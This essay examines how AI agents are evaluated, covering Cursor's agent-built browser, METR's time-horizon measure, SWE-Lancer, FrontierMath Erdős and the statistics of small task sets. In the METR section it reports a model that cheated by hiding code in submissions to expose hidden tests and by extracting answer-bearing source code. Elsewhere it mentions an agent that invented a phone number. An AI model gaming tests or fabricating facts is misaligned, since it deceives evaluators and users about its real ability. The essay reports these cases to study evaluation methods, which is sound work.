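Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reported an even larger project in January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code. Kapoor and colleagues estimate the cost at $10,000 to $50,000. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on social media, "We built a browser", according to an extract in Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*.

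Two days after Lin's post, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reports searching back through 100 versions of the code without finding one that compiled cleanly. The article proposes that a browser should at least compile and display a trivial web page before anyone claims to have built it.

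The browser met that standard within days. Cursor added build instructions, and Willison (2026), a programmer, followed them and got a working window, as he reports in a note also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own blog looked mostly right, apart from some misplaced icons and badly styled buttons. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he was very surprised to see one so soon.

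In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview published by Willison, Lin said he was studying how a large number of agents work together. The browser gave them something to work on, and he never meant it to be usable. His team let the agents introduce small errors because waiting for every change to compile would have slowed the group down. This probably explains much of what embedding-shapes found. The agents also chose to use outside code for some parts, including page layout, which Lin said they perhaps should have written themselves.

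The browser fits the diagnosis of Kapoor and colleagues better than the compiler does. In the original post, Lin's core question was whether adding more agents makes it possible to build larger software. But Lin gave no build instructions and did not say what would count as a working browser, so readers supplied their own standards. The choice of standard still affects the verdict. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, placing it in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. Poor maintainability is a serious defect in a product, but it is weak evidence of whether agents can divide up work without getting in each other's way.

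### What remains after the concessions

Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank agents, and that one success shows a task is feasible but not how often agents succeed at it. But a single success refutes a claim that agents can't do the task more directly than any number of average scores on other tasks could. Logs add a different kind of evidence, such as the invented phone number, which shows that an agent that sometimes asks for help may at other times make something up, though one run can't show how often.

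The concession about ranking may be slightly too broad. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive Claude models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel. Differences that large are probably not noise. But Carlini does not report how many times he ran each model or whether their tools stayed the same, so his results are better evidence that the models improved than of how much each one improved on the last.

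### Early warning

The main practical reason Kapoor and colleagues give for open-world evaluations is early warning. If institutions learn of an ability while it is still expensive, they have time to prepare before it becomes common. In *Fortune*, Goldman (2026) describes Cursor's browser as an early sign of abilities that better tools and lower prices could suddenly make usable at scale.

The browser offers some support for this. In three days, embedding-shapes built a smaller one with a single agent, and its 20,000 lines of code can display ordinary web pages. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) reported it on 27 January, less than two weeks after Cursor's post. A person directed that agent throughout, and the two browsers differ greatly in scope, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure falling costs. It may instead show that a basic browser never required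 a swarm of agents. Either way, anyone who took Cursor's experiment as a warning about an expensive ability had very little time to prepare before a cheaper version appeared.

Feasibility alone is not enough to forecast a flood of apps. Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and ends in a published app with probability p. The average cost per published app is then

cost per published app = c / p

At $25 an attempt, excluding the cost of checking for approval, each successful app costs an average of about $28 if the success rate is 90% and $2,500 if it is 1%. A spammer might pay $28 thousands of times but probably wouldn't pay $2,500. The one success in the experiment makes a 1% rate unlikely, but the cost per app could still fall anywhere in a wide range. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success rates for a given budget where they can. They could report only the cost of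 an attempt from their own experiment, because just one run went as far as submission.

Obstacles that have little to do with an agent's ability may still matter a great deal to the risk. In the iOS test, people set up the developer account and handled two-factor authentication, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether an agent can prepare an app and get it through review. But Apple uses such checks partly to make sure that a person is responsible for each account, and they would slow down a spammer whose accounts Apple kept closing. A spammer can reuse a setup, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but their experiment did not test how long one account would last.

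A warning can also come late. Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's reviews already seem to have slowed, possibly because people are using coding agents, although the number of new apps is still well below its 2016 peak. Apple would need its own submission records to tell whether the problem is approaching or has already begun. Evaluators could help by repeating a task with each new model and recording the cost and the human help needed, since a decline in both over time is a better basis for a forecast than one success. However, these comparisons become less reliable over time because solutions and logs from earlier attempts accumulate online, where later agents can find them.

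How much evidence a warning requires depends on what people will do in response. Telling Apple privately took almost no effort and could do little harm if the threat proved small, so one success was enough to justify it. Before adopting a rule that made publication slower or more expensive for every honest developer, Apple would have good reason to find out how often agents succeed, how much each success costs, and whether its existing checks already stop them.

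## The case for combining the two

Some benchmark builders think that a single suite can contain many tasks and still test work that matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, places short and long tasks on one scale of difficulty, so that results on the short tasks help to interpret results on the long ones. OpenAI has weighted tasks by what a client paid for them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has collected important unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. All three run short of consequential tasks, but at different points.

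### A ladder of difficulty

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each agent then attempts each task six times independently.

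METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which converts the length of a task into a probability of success. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

The slope β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.7 gives just under two doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two hours. The same agent would complete about 20% of tasks that take a person 32 hours. Its 99% horizon would be only about five minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more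 tasks, and they would have to be very short.

The ladder makes good use of small tasks because every result helps to place the curve. The resulting horizon is measured in hours, so it has no upper limit. It can also change less than a pass rate when the task suite changes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. A pass rate would have shifted with the mix of easy and hard tasks, as scores on Agents' Last Exam did between versions.

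### How few tasks hold up the top

To measure an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR without a firm upper limit on the model's ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other times are estimates, largely because paying experts to work for days is expensive.

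An agent that passes three of the five longest tasks has a success rate of 60% on them. One more failure would lower the rate to 40%, below the 50% threshold that defines the horizon. METR's method softens this effect because it runs each task several times and fits the curve to the whole suite. But short tasks that every leading agent passes provide little information about where the curve crosses 50%.

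The published intervals are correspondingly wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours. When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

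Choices in the analysis also matter more for the most capable agents. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier ones. A suite with many tasks near the limit of the best agents would have constrained the curve more tightly, so regularisation would have had less effect on the estimates.

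### One model, three horizons

The same weakness appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimated horizon depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

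| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The largest value is about 24 times the smallest, or more than four and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress.

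Each rule is defensible for some purpose. A company that wants work done within its rules should count cheating as failure. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated avoids guessing what it would have done honestly, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting those runs as successes measures how good the model is at obtaining a pass, which is not the ability METR wanted to measure.

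Disagreement over how to score cheating matters much more when long tasks are scarce than it would in a plain average. If an agent cheats on 5 of 228 tasks, the choice to count them as passes or failures changes its pass rate by about two percentage points. If those five are the longest tasks in the suite, the same choice can determine whether the agent's horizon can be measured at all.

METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, but based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The suite had more than 200 tasks but could not provide a usable number for the question that mattered most to the decision.

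### Adding rungs

METR has since tried other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another was to assess a set of conceptual arguments. METR described the evaluation as preliminary.

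In November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Sayash Kapoor, the leading advocate of open-world evaluations, welcomed the change. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful.

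The open-ended tasks extend the suite to longer work, but METR's own staff had to judge the proposed evaluations. That part of the suite therefore lacks the cheap automatic grading that allowed METR to run hundreds of tasks. Newsroom America also describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. If METR has not timed people on most of them, the suite has more long tasks, but how long they take people is still uncertain.

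### Length and stakes

The time a task takes humans is only a rough measure of its difficulty and a worse measure of its consequence. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. A program scored all of them, none involved other autonomous agents, and very few punished mistakes. A task that takes a human 16 hours can still let the agent undo every error. Success on such a task is weak evidence that the agent would be careful with a live database, where one wrong command can destroy the data.

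Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies shows much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of that data, estimating that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each rate is plotted at the midpoint of its range, a logistic curve through the two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours. In May, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

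Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and these come from different companies' models doing different work. OpenAI's researchers also know their projects well, so a job that takes one of them three hours might take an outsider much longer. METR times people with little prior knowledge of the task, which lengthens its horizons. Even so, the gap is large enough that a 16-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over 16 hours of important work.

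The slope deserves as much attention as the midpoint. OpenAI's two figures imply a slope of about 0.46 per doubling. At that slope, the 80% horizon would be about an eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with a quarter in the invented example. An employer who needs dependable work would therefore have to limit the agent to tasks much shorter than the headline figure.

### Weighting tasks by value

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, expresses an agent's score in dollars. It contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, for which freelancers earned $1 million in total. In some tasks the agent writes code, which must pass tests that operate the finished program as a user would. In others it acts as a manager choosing between proposals, and it passes if it makes the same choice as the original manager.

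The benchmark credits an agent with the original fee for each task it passes. The coding jobs range from a $50 bug fix to a $32,000 feature, so the most expensive one counts as much as 640 of the cheapest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, earned about $208,000 of the $500,800 available in the public part of the benchmark. The tasks have stakes outside the benchmark, but nobody paid for the agents' work and it had no live effects.

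Weighting by fees fixes a real fault in a plain average, which treats a small repair and a major feature as equal. It also makes the score less stable. Let w be the weight of each task and x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The weighted score is

S = Σwx / Σw

If the results are independent and each has the same variance v, the variance of the score is

Var(S) = v × Σw² / (Σw)²

With n equally weighted tasks, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would produce a score of the same stability:

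effective number of tasks = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose the weights of 100 tasks add up to 1, with one task carrying half the weight and the other 99 sharing the rest equally. The large task contributes 0.25 to Σw², and the others contribute about 0.0025 between them. The effective number of tasks is 1 / 0.2525, or about 3.96, so the score is about as stable as an equally weighted average over four tasks.

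SWE-Lancer is less extreme. The effective number of tasks is always at least the total weight divided by the largest single weight. SWE-Lancer's fees total $1 million and none exceeds $32,000, so its effective number is at least 31. The true figure is probably much higher, since most of the jobs paid far less than the maximum, but the guaranteed minimum is far below 1,400.

An evaluator can compromise by weighting tasks by the square root of their value. In the example with 100 tasks, the large task is worth 99 times as much as each of the others. Square-root weights cut its share of the score from 50% to about 9% and raise the effective number of tasks from about 4 to about 60. The score is then much steadier, but buyers can no longer read it as a sum of money. Publishing the plain pass rate beside the earnings would keep both figures easy to interpret, and a large difference between them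 would alert readers that a few expensive jobs were driving the result.

Running an agent more times on the $32,000 job would show more precisely how often it can do that job, but not how it performs on other $32,000 jobs. To measure that, the evaluator needs several expensive jobs, which are rare in the market and slow to turn into tasks. Expensify, which makes expense-management software, posted the jobs in SWE-Lancer, so even the cheap ones mostly concern its code.

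Fees also don't fully reflect how consequential a task is. A $50 repair may fix a security flaw that would let thieves steal every customer's data. In SWE-Lancer, an agent that fails a job earns nothing, even if its faulty code would have cost a real client far more than the fee. Weighting tasks by value can therefore reward an agent's gains while ignoring the size of its losses, which matter just as much to anyone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised.

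Some benchmark builders use economic value to choose which domains to cover. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover eleven domains, including chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the most capable models, so they reject suites that represent the whole economy. Leaving out a domain gives it a weight of zero, and this choice depends on a forecast of where AI revenue will come from. Such a suite may be useful to an investor but is of little use to an insurance company.

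### Important problems with cheap checks

A computer can check a mathematical proof even if nobody has solved the problem before. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses this to test agents on 68 research problems that were still open. The problems come from a catalogue of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and importance. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

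The agent has to write its proof, or disproof, in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A separate checker replays every step in a sealed environment that the agent can't alter, and confirms that the agent has proved exactly the stated problem without adding assumptions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions by hand. Referees can judge whether an argument is new or well explained, but they have to repeat the work for every new agent.

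This design doesn't have to assume that its tasks resemble real research, because they are real research, and a correct answer is valuable apart from the score. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI's successes in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." The design addresses this complaint because Epoch AI fixed the list of problems in advance and reported the failures too.

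Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it eventually solved five. The table covers all the attempts at those five problems.

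| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Counts towards score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 74: infinite networks that are close to two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 548: networks that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
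| 571: growth rates of networks that avoid a fixed pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining problems and solved none.

The 3% score allows a fair comparison between models at a fixed price, while the five solutions are closer to an upper bound. All three additional solutions cost more than $300, so repeating the benchmark at its normal budget might not have found them.

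Problem 1 is an example of what a fixed budget can leave out. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. In 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom call this probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem. GPT-6 Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

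The model found this disproof during the main run only because of a pricing error. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software used a cheaper model's rates and let it spend well over $300. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and excluded the $405 solution. A fair comparison required this, but it meant that perhaps the most historically significant result did not count towards the score.

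### How the supply runs out

Bloom's standard admitted only about a tenth of the open problems in his catalogue. Benchmark builders who relax it can include far more. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and resolved nine. It took whatever volunteers had translated into Lean. They also describe another benchmark with 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, but the significance of those conjectures is uncertain. Even when solutions are easy to check, a larger suite tends to contain less important problems.

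The 68 are also not fully independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Bloom accepts that one new idea could conceivably solve all seven, though he would be surprised. If the seven were always solved or missed together, they would act as one task with a weight of seven, and the formula for weighted tasks would give an effective number of 42.

Solving problems also uses up the suite. By 29 October 2026, about two months after the launch, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. To limit contamination, Epoch AI can remove any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

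For a model trained on data that includes all 17 solutions, 51 problems would remain. GPT-6 Astra would score zero on those 51, since both problems it solved within the budget are among the 17. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, so a later model could be much better at mathematics and still score less than 3%. New problems could replace the 17, but Bloom would have to judge their importance.

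Even with 68 problems, the benchmark also can't rank four of the five models, because all four scored zero. Easier problems would separate them, as METR's easier tasks do, but problems whose proofs merit publication in a good journal are rarely easy.

Proofs that are easy to check can also be very expensive to write. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. An agent could find a correct argument and run out of money before it finished the translation, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model has no useful ideas about these problems.

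Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean. Some engineering goals are almost as easy to check, such as training a small language model faster, because a clock can measure the improvement. Much consequential work has no such test, including choosing which problem to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research, but their benchmark supplies the questions. METR's task of designing a useful evaluation comes closer to testing that skill, but it needed expert judges.

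## What a small number of tasks can establish

An agent that passes the only task it attempts scores 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on tasks of that kind runs from 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes lower rates because an agent with a true rate below 2.5% would pass less than once in forty tries. If evaluators calculated such an interval for every agent they tested, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true rate.

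Ten tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's pass rate. If an agent passes 3 of 10 tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. If it passes 150 of 500, the same rate, the interval runs from 26% to 34%. With ten tasks, an evaluator can tell a nearly hopeless agent from a nearly perfect one, but can't tell whether an agent that scored 30% would fail most jobs or complete most of them. These intervals also assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question. Few benchmark builders choose tasks that way, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

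### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution, or bell curve. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the agent passes every task, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width. One success in one attempt would then seem to prove that the agent never fails. The table compares this method with the exact interval and with the Wilson interval, which adds terms that pull the estimate towards 50% when n is small.

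| Passes | Normal approximation | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 150 of 500 | 26% to 34% | 26% to 34% | 26% to 34% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. They had set the true success rates themselves, so they could count how often each interval contained the true rate. On small sets, the normal approximation and the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, both missed it far too often. The exact interval was wider than necessary.

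For a single agent, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that every success rate is equally likely. Both take a line or two of code. When tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about one text, results within a group tend to be correlated, so they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups instead. The seven problems about Sidon sets in FrontierMath Erdős are such a group.

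### Variation between tasks and between runs

An evaluator can collect ten results by running ten tasks once each or one task ten times. The intervals above would be the same, but the first set of results is about a kind of work and the second is about a single task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of luck. For n tasks with k runs of each, their formula amounts to

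variance of the average score = σ²/n + E[p(1 − p)] / (nk)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, σ is the standard deviation of that chance across tasks, and E is the average over tasks. The first term reflects which tasks the evaluator happened to choose, and the second reflects luck within individual runs. Repeating the same tasks shrinks only the second term.

Suppose an agent's success rate p varies between tasks, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.5 − 0.5² − 0.35², or 0.1275. The table shows four ways to divide up 100 runs.

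| Tasks | Runs of each | Variance from tasks | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1225 | 0.0013 | 35 points |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0245 | 0.0013 | 16 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0061 | 0.0013 | 9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 5 points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same five tasks would leave a standard error of almost 16 points, because repeating a task gives no information about how the agent would do on other tasks. An evaluator who treated the 100 runs on five tasks as 100 independent results could report an interval of 40% to 60%, which would be far too narrow.

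The first term disappears if the claim is only about the tasks in the suite. Milletarì and Kundu point out that, with enough runs, evaluators can estimate an agent's average on a fixed benchmark to any desired precision. A mathematician who wants to know whether an agent can solve one open problem doesn't need a sample of problems, but would need one to judge the agent's ability in mathematics generally.

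The table also assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. If it costs C to create a task and c to run it once, the evaluator gets the lowest variance for the money by running each task about

k = √( (C / c) × E[p(1 − p)] / σ² )

times. In the example, the ratio of the two variances is close to 1. An evaluator who pays $1,000 to create each task and $10 for each run should therefore run every task about ten times. If a run also costs $1,000, as it can with long tasks, one run of each is best.

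### What repeated runs can show

Repeated runs of a task show how consistent an agent is. The pass^k measure from τ-bench requires all k runs of a task to succeed, while the more optimistic pass@k requires only one success. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An evaluator can estimate both by running each task more than k times and calculating the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeds (pass^k) or at least one does (pass@k). For example, ten runs with five successes contain 45 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 10 of the pairs (22%), and at least one succeeds in 35 (78%).

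Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass@5 and pass^5 scores. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The first has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second scores 50% on both. A user who can check the work and retry would prefer the first agent, but someone who needs to know in advance which jobs will go well would prefer the second.

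Real agents fall in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks from SWE-bench. The runs cover three models, each in two scaffolds and at two randomness settings, with ten attempts at every task for each combination. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9%, and its chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5) was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. A large part of the variation in its results must therefore have come from differences between tasks.

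The score on the whole benchmark also changed from run to run. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. Scores still varied when the models were set to choose their most likely output at every step. DeepSWE-preview's single-run scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If two equally good agents both varied that much, their single-run scores would differ by three points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that many reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

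As a rough check on the worked example, that 1.5-point figure implies a standard deviation between tasks of about 0.34, close to the example's 0.35. The three models were fairly small or mid-range by current standards, and the strongest was also the most consistent, so the leading agents may vary less.

### When more tasks barely help

An evaluator also chooses a scaffold, and a model may do well mainly because that scaffold suits it. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, extends the split between tasks and runs to any condition the evaluator could have chosen differently. The evaluator first decides what the ranking is meant to measure. Differences that would persist under other conditions are signal, and the rest are noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total variance, from 0 to 1.

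A task that is equally hard for every model adds no noise to a ranking, because it lowers all the scores together. A task or scaffold that happens to favour one model does. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents. For models tested on t tasks in each of s scaffolds, their formula can be written as

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(ts))

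M is the variance between models, T is the variance from particular tasks favouring particular models, S is the variance from particular scaffolds favouring particular models, and R is the remaining variance. With invented values of M = 1, T = 2, S = 1 and R = 3.3, two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.45 for 5 tasks, 0.64 for 50 and 0.66 for 500. Reliability with two scaffolds cannot exceed 0.67, because adding tasks does not reduce S/s, where s is the number of scaffolds. With four scaffolds and 50 tasks, it is 0.77.

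Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and thirteen from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks selected from existing benchmarks. On the nine HAL benchmarks, the reliability of a ranking depended mostly on what was being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. A company that will deploy one of the tested combinations can therefore trust the rankings much more than a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general.

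They also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, the benchmark of web tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers. A scaffold often changed which tasks a model solved without making the model better overall.

On Online Mind2Web, model rankings from 300 tasks had a reliability of 0.148. Infinitely many similar tasks would raise that to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, the largest possible gain from adding tasks was 0.097, and only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, could exceed a reliability of 0.75 that way. An evaluator who wants to rank models on the other seven should spend money on testing more scaffolds rather than adding tasks.

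This doesn't justify using only a handful of tasks, because the nine benchmarks had between 33 and 307 tasks each and their results already included most of the benefit of extra tasks. In the invented example, going from 5 tasks to 50 raises reliability by 0.19, while going from 50 to 500 adds only 0.03. With one task and one scaffold, an evaluator can't tell how much of the score reflects the model's ability and how much reflects the choice of task or scaffold.

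The estimates of scaffold effects are also uncertain. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one or two built for that benchmark. Two general scaffolds might agree more closely. For Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues add that reliability is lower when the models are close in ability, so low reliability need not mean the benchmark is badly made.

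### A few tasks of each kind

A fixed number of tasks gives a much more reliable ranking when spread over several benchmarks than when concentrated in one. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking from a single benchmark has a reliability of about 0.44 as a guide to performance across different kinds of agent tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark, or 126 in all, would give 0.71 for $8,144, 83% less than the cost of the full set. The Harbor Index data showed a similar pattern.

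The pooled estimates agreed with the rankings from four outside benchmarks better than a simple average of HAL scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. Even with pooling, the order of many models ranked next to each other was little more certain than a coin toss.

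In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) asked how early an evaluator could stop and still reach the same decision as with the full benchmark. He replayed public results in random order, comparing two agents at a time. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it covered every required task group, led to wrong conclusions in at most 5% of cases and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided.

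| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: operating apps through code | 585 | 15% | 88 |
| τ-bench, later public version: customer service | 278 | 25% | 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| SWE-bench Lite: software repairs | 300 | More than 95% | More than 285 |

The smallest number of tasks that sufficed was about 70, a figure based on only four agents. The software benchmarks needed far more because many comparisons were too close to decide. After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, 94% of comparisons were still undecided. An evaluator who wants to know only whether one agent leads by more than ten points can stop sooner, after 35% of SWE-bench Lite. On τ-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% of the full price, but it always left out some of the required kinds of work and led to several wrong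 conclusions.

These shares show how much of an existing benchmark an evaluator needs to run to reach the same decision as they would from running all of it. Huang doesn't claim that the shares would predict results on new tasks.

### Choosing informative tasks

An evaluator can do better than random selection by leaving out tasks that hardly separate the agents. If every agent passes a task, or every agent fails it, the task doesn't help rank them. In a standard model of test results, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that pass. This is 0.25 when half the agents pass and less than 0.05 when only 5% do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed.

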